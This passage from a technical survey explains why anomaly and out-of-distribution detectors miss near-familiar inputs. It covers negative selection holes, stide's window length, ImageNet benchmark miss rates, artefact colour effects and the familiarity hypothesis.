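| 9 | 320 | 4,438 | 7% |
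| 8 | 88 | 21,076 | 32% |

Lowering $r$ from 10 to 8 makes the complete set nine times smaller but multiplies the number of holes by 33. The paper suggests keeping the number of self strings at or below $2^r$ to avoid having many holes. That rule alone looks far too lenient, because $r = 8$ satisfies it ($2^8 = 256$) even though a third of all new strings are holes. The paper also recommends counting the holes before choosing $r$, and gives an algorithm for it. The running time grows linearly with the number of self strings but exponentially with $r$.

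In *Efficient Algorithms for String-Based Negative Selection*, Elberfeld and Textor later showed how to build a compressed version of the complete set in polynomial time, for any self set and any $r$. A string's score can then be the number of detector strings in the complete set that match it, and in *Negative Selection Algorithms*, Textor describes setting a threshold on that number. In the four-bit example, 0100 scores 4 and 0110 scores 2. The holes 0010 and 1011 score 0, but so do both self strings, so any threshold that flags the holes also flags the self strings.

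Holes can also be useful. They lie close to self strings, so D'haeseleer and colleagues suggest that a user may not mind missing them when the data are noisy. For *An Immunological Model of Distributed Detection and Its Application to Computer Security*, Hofmeyr (1999) recorded the connections on a university network for 50 days and trained on the first 43. The last week contained 869 different normal connections, 137 of which had not occurred before. A detector without holes would have flagged all 137. But an attack can fall in the same hole as a harmless variation, and the detector cannot distinguish the two.

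### A different rule, or a different view of the data

Other matching rules have holes too. D'haeseleer and colleagues expect them in almost all practical rules with a fixed matching probability, and Hofmeyr gives a short argument for rules that are also symmetric, meaning that if $a$ matches $b$ then $b$ matches $a$. Suppose the self set contains every string that a new string $a$ matches, except $a$ itself. By symmetry, any detector that matches $a$ must be either one of those self strings or $a$. The program deletes the self strings because they match themselves, and deletes $a$ because it matches them, so no detector is left to match $a$, which makes it a hole.

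The argument applies only if each detector string matches at least one string besides itself. D'haeseleer and colleagues point out that it does not apply to a rule with adjustable precision, because a very specific detector string can then fill each gap. However, this requires a detector string for every small gap. The argument also proves only that some self sets produce holes. The number of holes a given self set produces depends on how similar its strings are to each other.

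Hofmeyr's remedy is to give each computer on a network its own representation of the data. Suppose a second computer reads the bits of every string in the order 1, 4, 2, 3 before matching. The self strings become 0101 and 1001, and the old hole 0010 becomes 0001. Neither self string starts with 00 any more, and the detector string 0010 now survives and catches the old hole. The second computer also catches the first computer's other hole, 1011. It has two holes, 0001 and 1000 in the original order, but the first computer flags both. Together they cover all 14 new strings.

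Reordering can't always do this. If the self set contains every string that differs from $a$ in exactly one bit, then for every $r$ below $l$, any $r$ bits of $a$ also occur in some self string, whatever order a computer reads them in. Hofmeyr therefore tried scrambling the strings more thoroughly. One method cuts each string into bytes and replaces every byte using a random lookup table, so different strings stay different. Another uses a random-number generator, which takes little computation but can give a new string the same code as a familiar one.

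He tested both in a simulation of 50 computers with 100 detector strings each. Every string had 49 bits and encoded a connection: two computers and the service they used. The table shows how the detection rate changed compared with the plain representation, for three artificial sets of new connections. (The distances are converted from the nearness values he reports.)

| New strings | Mean distance to nearest familiar string | Lookup tables | Random-number generator |
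|---|---|---|---|
| Random connections inside the network | 3.4 bits | × 1.60 | × 3.46 |
| Random connections to outside computers | 12.7 bits | × 0.99 | × 0.85 |
| Random bits | 13.7 bits | × 1.00 | × 0.77 |

The gain appeared only for the near-familiar strings, where one would expect the holes to be. For distant strings, the lookup tables made no difference and the random-number generator made results worse. Scrambling also scatters the self strings, so the program has to delete more candidates before one survives. At one setting, the program needed about four tries per detector string with the real self set, but about 6,200 with a random self set of the same size. Hofmeyr concluded that lookup tables with the r-contiguous rule gave the best balance.

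The logs also contained seven real intrusions, and holes did little to hide them. At its most sensitive setting, the system flagged every new connection in all seven, though it also raised about 70 false alarms a day.

### Sliding a window along a stream

The second detector, stide (short for "sequence time-delay embedding"), works on sequences of system calls, which are the requests a running program makes to the operating system to open files, start processes and so on. Stide slides a window of fixed length along a record of normal calls and stores every sequence that appears in the window. In operation, it slides the same window along new calls and registers a mismatch whenever a sequence isn't in the store.

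Suppose the training stream is AABBA and the test stream is ABA. With a window of 2, stide stores AA, AB, BB and BA. The test stream contains only AB and BA, so stide finds no mismatch. With a window of 3, it stores AAB, ABB and BBA. ABA isn't in the store, so stide flags it.

The choice of window makes an extreme difference here. At length 2 the store holds all four possible pairs, so stide accepts every stream of As and Bs, however long. At length 3, the only streams it accepts are pieces of the training stream. (After BBA the next window would have to begin with BA, and no stored sequence does.)

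Tan and Maxion (2002), in *Why 6?*, call a sequence like ABA a *minimal foreign sequence*: it never occurs in the training data, but every shorter part of it does. Write $W_w(x)$ for the set of all sequences of length $w$ in a stream $x$, and $T$ for the training data. Stide's blind spot then consists of every new stream $x$ with

$$W_w(x) \subseteq W_w(T)$$

Stide misses a new stream exactly when all its minimal foreign sequences are longer than the window. In practice, stide also counts the mismatches in a set of recent windows, such as the last 20, and compares the count with a threshold. Tan and Maxion note that no adjustment to this step can detect a foreign sequence that never registered as a mismatch.

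### Why six?

The researchers who built stide had found by trial that they needed a window of at least six to detect every intrusion in their collection, but nobody knew why. Another group had found that a window of two was enough on its own data.

Tan and Maxion first tested stide on artificial data. Their training stream had a million elements drawn from eight symbols, and about 98% of it repeated the sequence 1 to 8. They built minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 from pieces that occurred only rarely in the training stream, and inserted one at a time into a stream of common sequences. They chose each one so that its edges didn't form other new sequences with the surrounding data. Then they ran stide with windows from 2 to 15, which made 112 combinations. It detected the inserted sequence whenever the window was at least as long as the sequence, and registered nothing in the other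 28 combinations.

They also ran a detector that estimates how probable each symbol is given the preceding ones. It detected the inserted sequence at every window length. So this blind spot belongs to stide's way of comparing sequences and not to sliding windows in general, although building the sequences from rare pieces gave the probability-based detector something to find. (Whether running several sequence detectors together would help is a separate matter.)

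Next they looked for minimal foreign sequences in the original intrusion records. In ten of the eleven traces they list for the mail program sendmail, the shortest had length two. The remaining trace, from an attack called "decode", contained just one, of length six: fork, connect, close, close, connect, open. With a window of five, stide detects nothing in that trace, because every shorter part of the sequence is familiar. The "magic number" of six came from this one sequence, and without it a window of two would have been enough for the sendmail attacks.

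Tan and Maxion warn that they don't know whether the attack caused this sequence. It might be ordinary behaviour that the training data lacked. Li and Das (2004), in *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, found the same six calls in a second run of the attack, which makes it less likely that they appeared in the first run by chance. Some normal but rare event could still have occurred in both runs.

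### A window can also be too long

According to Tan and Maxion, an overly long window costs computing power but doesn't affect accuracy. That holds only if the training data include all normal behaviour. Li and Das drop this assumption and prove that the window has an upper limit too. Let $m_{\text{attack}}$ be the length of the shortest sequence in the attack that is missing from the training data, and $m_{\text{normal}}$ the same for further normal data. Stide detects the attack without any false alarms on the normal data exactly when

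$$m_{\text{attack}} \le w \le m_{\text{normal}} - 1$$

Sometimes no window length satisfies both conditions, as their small examples show when combined. Suppose the training stream is aba, the attack is ababa, and another normal stream is baba. The shortest sequence in the attack that is absent from the training stream is bab, so the window must be at least 3 to detect the attack. But bab also occurs in the other normal stream, so the window must be at most 2 to avoid a false alarm.

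More training data raises the upper limit, but longer windows need far more of it. The largest set of distinct system calls in the stide data had 53 members, which allows 2,809 pairs and about 22 billion sequences of six. The normal sendmail record had 1.8 million calls, so it could contain at most one in 12,000 of the sequences of six. Most of the rest would never occur in practice, but we can't tell from the record which ones would. Tan and Maxion add that engineers may be unable to choose the best window in advance, because it depends on the attack and normal data contain no foreign sequences.

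An attacker who knows the window length can evade the detector by padding or rearranging an attack until every foreign sequence in it is longer than the window. Tan and Maxion's preliminary results suggested that this is possible. Li and Das are less worried, because most attacks leave many minimal foreign sequences and the attacker would have to hide them all. They counted 68 in each run of one attack on xlock, a screen-locking program, but only two in one run of the decode attack, so the amount of protection depends heavily on the attack.

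### From lists of parts to trained networks

Stide and negative selection both check an input part by part, so they miss new combinations of familiar parts. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because those combinations score exactly as low as familiar inputs. Checking larger parts catches more of these combinations but also causes more false alarms on normal variation.

A trained network has no list of parts to inspect. Its features are graded, each may respond to several things at once, and training determines what they respond to. A limited version of the result still holds exactly. If two inputs produce the same feature vector, every score computed from that vector is the same for both, including Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances. But nobody can find such pairs by looking through the training images, as one can with strings. How a network comes to represent new inputs with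 familiar features depends on its training.

The parallel with stide is closest for detectors that keep a memory of small pieces. Zhu and colleagues' industrial detector scores a photograph by its most unusual patch. If every patch of a faulty product looked normal and only the arrangement was wrong, that score should stay low. But the parallel is only approximate, because a deep network's features for a patch also reflect some of the patch's surroundings, so a misplaced part may change them.

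The exact results also don't prove that trained networks must miss new combinations. Training can produce a feature that responds to a whole combination, such as a red border together with a black pictogram, and a score that uses this feature could flag a sign with one but not the other. Stide's stored sequences and window length determine whether it will flag a given stream, but with a trained network, someone has to run the test to find out.

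## Which near-familiar inputs are missed today, and how often?

Most current tests use ImageNet's thousand classes as the familiar data and photographs of other things as the new inputs. With a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the best recent networks and detectors miss between 17% and 65% of near-familiar images, depending on the test set. On photographs of clearly different things, the same networks can miss as few as 1%.

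### Near and far test sets

OpenOOD, the benchmark that many of these studies follow, has two near test sets, SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 photographs and is the hard half of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which Sagar Vaze and colleagues published in 2022. They sorted the unused categories of ImageNet-21k, the larger collection that the thousand classes come from, by how close they are in meaning to those classes, and SSB-hard holds the closest ones. NINCO, short for "no ImageNet class objects", has almost 5,900 photographs. Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues built it in 2023 after finding that many supposedly new test images showed an object from one of the thousand classes. They inspected every photograph in NINCO to make sure it showed no such object.

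The three far sets are iNaturalist (plants), Textures (close-ups of surfaces and patterns) and OpenImage-O (a broad mix of photographs).

*Dataset identity, not novelty* (Lee and Kang, 2026) tested eleven detectors on eleven ImageNet networks. The table shows some of the detectors' miss rates at 95% acceptance. Mahalanobis++ is the Mahalanobis distance computed on feature vectors scaled to length one.

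| Network | Detector | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 V1 | Softmax | 85% | 76% | 53% | 66% | 64% |
| ResNet-50 V1 | Mahalanobis++ | 90% | 75% | 49% | 6% | 46% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | Energy | 95% | 95% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| ViT-B/16 | Mahalanobis++ | 70% | 52% | 12% | 56% | 40% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Softmax | 62% | 45% | 11% | 49% | 26% |
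| ConvNeXtV2-B | Mahalanobis++ | 49% | 25% | 1% | 29% | 9% |

Miss rates depend on the network as much as on the detector. ResNet-50 V1 and V2 differ only in their training recipe, yet the energy score missed 54% of iNaturalist images with V1 and 98% with V2. The V2 result is slightly worse than flagging 5% of images at random, which would miss 95%.

Averaged over all eleven networks, Mahalanobis++ missed 64% of near images and 34% of far ones. The high miss rate on near images is hard to infer from its AUROC on those sets, which was 79.9%.

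Detectors miss fewer inputs on stronger networks. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tried 21 detectors on each of eight networks and reported the best detector for each test set. Their best network on the older test sets was EVA02-L, a transformer with 305 million parameters. On that network, ViM, a score that combines features and logits, missed 33.1% of SSB-hard, and Mahalanobis++ missed 16.9% of NINCO. On the far sets, ViM missed 1.2% of iNaturalist and Mahalanobis++ missed 5.8% of OpenImage-O.

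These figures make the detectors look slightly better than they are, because picking the best of 21 for each test set requires labelled examples of the images that are supposed to be unknown. The SSB-hard figure is also suspect because EVA02-L has probably seen most of that set's categories with their correct names. They come from ImageNet-21k, which the network trained on before it learned the thousand classes. The ResNet-50 in the same study trained only on the thousand classes, and its best miss rate on SSB-hard was 73.1%. It is also a much smaller and older network, so pretraining can't account for the whole gap.

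### Familiar objects among the "new" images

With its best detector, EVA02-L missed 21.2% of Textures, more than it missed of NINCO, although Textures is supposed to be far from the training data. Much of this comes from errors in the test set. If a photograph labeled as new contains an object from one of the thousand training classes, a detector that accepts it may well be right, but the benchmark counts a miss.

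The NINCO team had drawn 400 images from each of eleven older test sets and removed every image with an ImageNet object in it. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran EVA02-L on the full sets and on what was left of these samples, again with the best detector for each:

| Test set | Images left of 400 | Miss rate, full set | Miss rate, cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 383 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| OpenImage-O | 368 | 5.8% | 4.3% |
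| Textures | 288 | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| SSB-easy | 151 | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 208 | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| Species | 172 | 40.2% | 15.1% |

Cleaning lowered the average miss rate over all eleven sets from 22.6% to 12.2%. It also put the sets in a more sensible order of difficulty. SSB-easy looked almost as difficult as SSB-hard on the full sets, but it is less than a third as difficult on the cleaned samples. After cleaning, the three far sets all have lower miss rates than NINCO.

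The cleaned samples are small. With 208 images, chance can move the SSB-hard figure by about six points either way. The drop from 33.1% to 24.0% is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The removed images were also not typical familiar images. If the sample of 400 is representative of SSB-hard, the detector accepted at most about 43% of the removed images, compared with 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. In many of the removed images, the familiar object may have been small, partly hidden or off to one side. It isn't obvious whether a detector should accept such images, and removing them from the test set avoids the question.

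### 655 new images inside ImageNet

For a newer test set, Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for novel images among ImageNet's own 50,000 validation photographs, which most studies treat as familiar by definition. Test sets usually take their novel images from elsewhere.

They started from a project called ReImageNet, whose annotators had relabelled all 50,000 images and left 2,597 without a class. The annotators had marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and the other 2,123 as "uncertain". Two people then examined every one of the 2,597 independently, with five kinds of evidence:

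- a description by the language model GPT-5.4, which could either choose one of the thousand classes or name something else
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original ImageNet label
- the classes that a vision-language model ranked as closest to the image
- the classes that ReImageNet's annotators often chose instead of the original label

Each of the two examiners decided whether the image was new, familiar or ambiguous. To count as new, it had to show something with a definite name outside the thousand classes, with no object from those classes visible. If the two disagreed, a third person joined them, and the image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

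The final set has 655 new images of 522 different things. Another 962 images turned out to show an ImageNet class, and 980 stayed ambiguous. Of the 474 images that ReImageNet had placed outside the thousand classes, only 205 were confirmed as new, while 197 contained a valid ImageNet object. These images are hard to classify even for people who know the label set well.

About 55% of the new images show something closely related to the class in their original label. For example, a tayra was labelled "weasel", a black-footed cat "lynx", a concert tuba "French horn" and a diesel locomotive "electric locomotive". The other images resemble their labels more loosely, such as a sky full of clouds labelled "wool" or a pattern of hexagons labelled "honeycomb".

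Detectors missed most of these images. EVA02-L's lowest miss rate was 65.0%, with Mahalanobis++. The lowest rate for any of 30 classifiers was 64.4%, from DINOv3-7B, a network with 6.7 billion parameters that learned its features without labels. The difference between these two rates is within the margin of error, which is almost four points either way for a sample of 655 images. ResNet-50 missed 80.2%.

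AUROC again makes the problem look milder than the miss rate does. EVA02-L's best AUROC on the 655 new images was 84.2%, slightly better than its 83.3% on IN1k-OOD, the hardest of the older sets. But its lowest miss rate on the new images was almost 17 points higher than the 48.2% it reached on IN1k-OOD.

### Why two thirds of them get through

The way these images were found makes them hard. Each one had already passed a human check as an example of a class it doesn't belong to, so the set consists of things that people mistake for the thousand classes. (This selection did not involve any of the detectors. ImageNet-O, an older set, consists of images that a ResNet-50 had confidently misclassified, so it is biased against that network in particular.)

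Close sibling classes explain only part of the difficulty. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models, which compare a photograph with the names of the classes. A softmax score on these comparisons missed an average of 83.1% of the sibling images and 75.6% of the images without a close sibling among the classes. The same score missed 60.9% of the images in NINCO.

The 655 images also come from the same source as the familiar ones, so they differ little from them in style, resolution or framing. When photographs from another collection differ in these ways, a detector can respond to the differences without detecting that the object is new. The new set differs from NINCO both in sharing this source and in containing images selected because they mislead people, so comparing the two sets can't separate the effects of these two differences.

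Another possible reason, which the study does not test, is that ImageNet's training images contain the same sort of mistakes. They probably do, because they were collected and checked in much the same way. At the validation set's rate of 1.3%, about 17,000 of the 1.28 million training images would be affected. A network trained on tayras labelled "weasel" may treat a tayra as familiar. Tayras are not among the class names but may be in the training data, so a miss rate computed from the class names counts them together with things the network never saw in training.

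The features themselves may hold enough information to catch most of these images. A method called NegLabel gives a vision-language model a second list of names, for things that are *not* among the classes. Write $a(x,t) = e^{\cos(x,t)/0.01}$ for the similarity between image $x$ and name $t$, where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With higher scores for less familiar images, the score is

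$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{other names}} a(x,t)}{\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{classes}} a(x,t) + \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{other names}} a(x,t)}$$

Raising the cosine by 0.01 multiplies $a$ by about 2.7, so the few closest names determine the score. A tayra can score high only if the second list contains "tayra" or a name very close to it.

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared several lists. With 5,000 dictionary words chosen for being far from every class, the eight models missed an average of 74.6% of the 655 images. With about 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 wrote as lookalikes of the thousand classes, they missed 58.6% on average, and the best model missed 51.3%. With the 522 correct names, the average fell to 13.8%, and the best model missed 6.0%. A real detector couldn't use the last list, because nobody has the correct names in advance, but the result shows that for most of these images the models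 can tell the new thing from the familiar one when given the right name.

The lookalike names, which were written for near-familiar images, also made detection of far images much worse. On iNaturalist, the average miss rate was 1.2% with the dictionary words and 40.4% with the lookalikes.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the novelty

Some detectors learn from examples of new images as well as familiar ones. Researchers usually test such a detector on held-out images from the same collection of new images they used to fit it. This test shows whether the detector has memorised individual pictures, but not whether it has learned what the collection looks like.

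For example, a detector fitted with photographs of plants as the new images could learn to flag anything that resembles ImageNet's few plant classes. It would then do very well on further plant photographs, and its benchmark score would suggest that it recognises novelty, even though the rule it learned would be useless for detecting an unfamiliar animal.

Lee and Kang measured how much of the reported performance is of this kind. They split each of OpenOOD's five collections of new images in half. Under the usual protocol, they fitted a detector on one half of a collection and tested it on the other half. Under the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on the other four collections and tested it on the same test images. They call the difference between the two results the inflation.

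The inflation was largest for detectors that fit a score to the network's whole feature vector. The table gives averages for a linear score of this kind, over eleven ImageNet networks and six architectures trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred classes:

| Familiar data | Measure | Usual protocol | Hold-out protocol | No fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Miss rate at 95% acceptance | 5.0% | 35.3% | 41.7% |
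| ImageNet | AUROC | 98.9% | 91.7% | 89.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Miss rate at 95% acceptance | 26.2% | 79.8% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | AUROC | 94.5% | 74.7% | 80.8% |

The last column shows VarRatio, a score that Lee and Kang built as a baseline. It compares an image's distance to the nearest class with the variance of its distances to all classes, and uses no new images. Fitting still helped a little on ImageNet once the test collection was held out, but it made results worse on CIFAR-100.

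On ImageNet, the usual protocol inflated AUROC by 15.1 points for SSB-hard (the larger of the two near sets), compared with 7.6 for NINCO and 2.8 for OpenImage-O.

A little geometry explains the effect. Let $\Delta_t$ be the displacement from the average familiar image to the average image of collection $t$, measured in feature space in units of the spread within each group. A linear detector scores images along one direction. If it has seen collection $t$, the best direction is along $\Delta_t$ itself, and the new and familiar scores are then $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert$ standard deviations apart. If it has seen only the other collections, it points along their average displacement, at an angle $\theta_t$ to $\Delta_t$, and the separation shrinks to $\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\cos\theta_t$. The loss is

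$$\lVert\Delta_t\rVert\,(1 - \cos\theta_t)$$

With a length of 3 and a cosine of 0.5, the separation drops from 3 to 1.5. This raises the miss rate from 9% to 56% in the earlier model with two bell curves. Across 274 combinations of network and input, the formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the measured inflation.

Lee and Kang tested what the detectors relied on by giving them an image's distances to every class in two forms. One form listed the distances in class order, so a detector could learn that closeness to a particular class was suspicious. The other sorted the same distances by size, which hid the classes. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 AUROC points with the classes visible and 3.1 with them hidden. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. Inflation was greater with the class-ordered distances on all 17 networks.

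The size of the detector mattered much less. With a fixed set of 13 inputs, increasing the parameters from 13 to 540,000 raised the inflation by only 1.6 points. Choosing a single constant on one designated collection, a common practice, caused no inflation. The softmax, energy and Mahalanobis++ results above also avoid this problem, because those scores involve no training on new images.

Even the hold-out figures may be optimistic for a deployed monitor. When Lee and Kang fitted on one collection instead of four, the inflation on ImageNet with visible classes rose from 8.3 to 13.7 points, so the result depends on how well the fitting collections cover later inputs. Benchmark photo collections probably resemble each other more than they resemble the inputs a monitor will receive in use.

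### Ink of the wrong colour

A near-familiar input can be a familiar scene with something foreign in it, such as a photograph of a skin lesion with pen marks beside it. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that detectors tended to miss the small artefacts that looked least like the part of the image that matters for the network's task. This is surprising because one would expect a foreign object to be easier to detect the less it resembles the training images.

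The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many didn't notice a person in a black gorilla suit walk through the scene.

The largest test used ISIC, a public collection of skin photographs. The networks trained on 25,266 images without ink, rulers or colour charts, learning to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The new inputs were 2,358 images with ink marks and 8,964 with colour charts, which the team sorted by colour. Lesions are mostly reddish brown, so red ink resembles them, unlike black or green ink. With the Mahalanobis score, the AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

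Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on seven benchmarks with three network architectures, and most methods showed the effect. On the skin photographs with a ResNet-18, the 17 methods that use the network's internal features lost an average of 7.1 AUROC points when the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, while the 13 that rely mainly on its output or second-to-last layer lost 1.5. The first group includes some of the strongest detectors, and methods that did better on lesion-coloured artefacts tended to lose slightly more when the colours differed.

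The difference between colours could have been due to something correlated with colour, such as the clinic that took the photograph. To test this, the team recoloured the red, orange and yellow charts black and gave the others the average colour of a lesion. Most methods still did worse on charts whose colour was unlike a lesion's.

An experiment with chest X-rays gives the clearest evidence that the network's task affects which inputs are missed. The networks learned to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear as bright regions, and the new inputs were X-rays with a small square covering 1% of the image. The Mahalanobis AUROC was on average 6.3 points lower for dark squares than for bright ones. The team then darkened the heart in every training image, trained new networks and tested them on the same squares. This time, the AUROC was 4.3 points lower for the bright squares.

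The effect also appeared in photographs of manufactured parts. When the new inputs were metal nuts with ink on them, the nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 71.0% for ink that resembled the nut and 36.9% for ink that did not. Below 50%, a detector tends to rate new images as more familiar than familiar ones. There were only 16 such images, so the exact figures are unreliable.

These misses can do harm because the artefacts also affect the diagnosis. The skin classifier's accuracy fell by 20 points on images with purple ink and 9 points on images with black ink.

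The study is limited evidence about current systems. Its main results are AUROCs, which don't give the miss rate at a working threshold. They also use each method's best setting, from 3,795 configurations in total. The networks were small by current standards, and the study excluded large pretrained models because their training data might have included the test images, so how far the effect extends to those models remains open.

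### The dog and the shark

An image can also be new because of the combination of objects in it. Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, show a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. In their example, the network's classes include dogs but not sharks. An ordinary classifier relied mainly on the dog and labelled the picture with 52.9% confidence. Dai, Chen and Yu attribute this to *simplicity bias*, a network's tendency to rely on easily learned cues, such as a dog's face, and neglect the rest of the scene.

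Their own system divides an image's features into several groups, called slots, that ideally correspond to objects or parts of objects. It classifies each slot separately and adds up the results. On the picture of the dog and the shark, the system's confidence was only 20.8%. One picture proves little, and lower confidence on such pictures helps a detector only if confidence stays high on familiar images.

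The system also records which combinations of labels occur in the training images, and sorts each test image by its own combination, or pattern. In a *single* pattern, all slots get the same label. A *typical* pattern is a mixture that also occurred in training, and an *atypical* pattern is a mixture that did not. For a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, Dai and colleagues found typical patterns in 54.9% of the familiar test images and atypical patterns in 67.9% of the far images, which came from iNaturalist. The near images, from SSB-hard, had typical patterns more often than the far images did. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the parts that near images share with familiar objects.

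This resembles stide's blind spot. A list of known combinations helps when the combination is new, as with the dog and the shark, but not when a new animal breaks down into parts that the network labels "dog" and "cat" and that mixture was already in the training data. For such images, the system uses a separate score based on the confidence of the slots. Over OpenOOD's near and far sets together, it beat OODD, a recent competing method, by 2.1 AUROC points with a ViT-B/16 network and by 0.7 points with DINOv2.

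Standard test sets are badly suited to measuring this kind of miss. NINCO and the 655 ImageNet images exclude any photograph that contains an object from a familiar class, so the dog and the shark could not appear in either. This rule keeps the labels clean, but it leaves out scenes where a familiar object can cause the detector to miss a new one, such as a road with ordinary cars and one unknown obstacle.

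### A sample of the blind spot

EVA02-L's best miss rate ranges from 1.2% on iNaturalist to 65.0% on the 655 ImageNet images. Neither figure is an overall miss rate for the network and its detector, because there is no complete list of new things to sample fairly. The four-point margin on the 65.0% covers only random variation among images found in the same way.

Most of these results also don't show whether a miss reflects a blind spot or a failure on one picture. To find out whether a detector misses tayras systematically, one needs many photographs of tayras. The 655 images show 522 different things, so at least 389 of them appear in only one photograph. When a detector misses one of these, it may have a blind spot for that kind of thing or may just have failed on that picture. Larger sets such as SSB-hard have enough images per category to tell, but a single miss rate for the whole set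 doesn't show which categories are missed systematically.

Researchers also find only the patterns they think to look for. The ISIC photographs had been public for years before anyone sorted the ink marks by colour, and averaging over all the ink would have hidden the difference between red and black. Unlike stide, EVA02-L with Mahalanobis++ has no known rule for which inputs it misses, so testing can only add more examples of misses.

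## Why does a trained network treat a new input as familiar?

A trained network turns an input into a feature vector, and a detector turns that vector into a score. A new input can look familiar because of either step. The network may give it nearly the same features as a familiar input, or the features may differ but the detector may give them similar scores despite the difference. It matters which step causes most of the misses, because fixing the features means training a different network, while changing the score can leave the network as it is.

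### Familiar features that fail to appear

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, study the largest logit, a score closely related to softmax confidence. Leaving out a constant, the logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum of features,

$$f_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, z_j$$

where $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the image and $w_{kj}$ is the weight that class $k$ gives it. The detector raises an alarm when even the largest logit is low. According to the *familiarity hypothesis*, this works mainly because new objects lack the features that the known classes rely on, and not because anything in the network responds to what is new about them. A detector might flag a tayra because some weasel features are missing. If enough of them are present, it accepts the tayra, whatever else the animal has that no weasel has.

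Some of the evidence comes from counting the features that each image activates. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes pushed about ten features above a fixed level, on average, while images of the other four classes pushed about six above it.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They took photographs with hand-drawn object outlines, replaced each object with a heavily blurred copy, and recorded which features changed. A feature that weakens under blurring must depend on the object, at least in part. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and gave it 857 images of seven other kinds. In the image with the lowest top logit, features that normally signal the object's presence and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2, compared with 1.3 for all other object-related features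 combined. Across the 857 images, these presence features explained nearly all the variation in the novelty score. In the images that looked most familiar, the new objects activated the presence features more strongly than the average familiar object did.

It is not very surprising that the score depends on familiar features, because the largest logit is a sum over features that training weighted for the known classes. The more informative result is that the score drops because of the object and not the background. The experiment doesn't show whether the network also has features that respond to the new objects, because they would hardly affect the score.

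The counts may not generalise either. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) point out in *COSTARR* that some studies found shorter feature vectors for new images than for familiar ones, while the developers of the PostMax detector found longer ones and based their method on that. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that there is no consistent pattern.

### Testing the hypothesis

Dietterich and Guyer derived three predictions and tested them.

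They expected the largest logit to beat Mahalanobis distance, because a logit uses only the features relevant to one class, while the distance uses all of them. It did so by a wide margin on five test sets. With six CIFAR-10 classes as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.88 for the largest logit and 0.60 for Mahalanobis distance. On a hard set of new ImageNet classes, the AUROCs were 0.73 and 0.52. But the result depends on the network. When Lee and Kang tested a newer network, ConvNeXtV2-B, Mahalanobis distance with features scaled to length one missed fewer near images than softmax confidence did.

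They also expected that hiding a familiar object would cause false alarms, because this removes familiar features. When they blurred the familiar objects and left the new ones sharp, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

Finally, they predicted that training on additional classes would help by giving the network more informative features. They picked ten CIFAR-100 classes as familiar and ten as new, then trained one network on the ten familiar classes alone and another on those ten plus the remaining 80. In both cases, the score used only the logits of the ten familiar classes. The AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.89. CIFAR-100 consists of groups of five related classes, so most of the new classes probably had a closely related class among the 80. Mahalanobis distance improved much less, reaching an AUROC of only 0.59, so it made poor use of the richer features.

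The formula also implies that if a photograph shows a familiar object next to a new one, the familiar object can raise a logit on its own, and the detector will miss the new object. Dietterich and Guyer state this without an experiment, and the picture of the dog and the shark from Dai and colleagues is one example. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each separately, which requires an object finder that also works on unknown objects. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (Enevoldsen, Gundersen and colleagues, 2023) confirmed for one small network and dataset that it is easy to deliberately alter new images so that they look familiar.

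### Features that training never required

Li and colleagues trace the cause to an earlier stage, when the classifier learns its features. Training rewards features that separate the familiar classes from each other, but not features that separate those classes from everything else.

The network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified about 95% of familiar images correctly. To do that, it needed some way to distinguish cats from vehicles. Fur or four legs might be enough, and dogs have both. On a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, the points for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, which fits the near-chance Mahalanobis AUROC of 0.537. A smaller network trained only on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with confidence as high as for real trucks.

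The X-ray experiment by Anthony and colleagues points the same way, because retraining on darkened hearts changed which squares were harder to detect.

Long training can narrow the features further. In *neural collapse*, which researchers have observed late in the training of classifiers, the features of each class shrink towards a single point. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the means of $C$ classes end up at the corners of a simplex with $C-1$ dimensions. For aeroplanes, cats and trucks the simplex is a triangle, so in the limit the features of the training images vary along only two directions, neither of which relates to the difference between cats and dogs. But new images need not collapse in the same way, and the evidence on whether collapse harms detection is mixed. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) reports that a training penalty which pulls each class closer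 together made detection worse, but the detector it recommends scales features to length one, which is known to cause early collapse. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) notes that compression separates the classes more clearly but may limit the diversity of the features.

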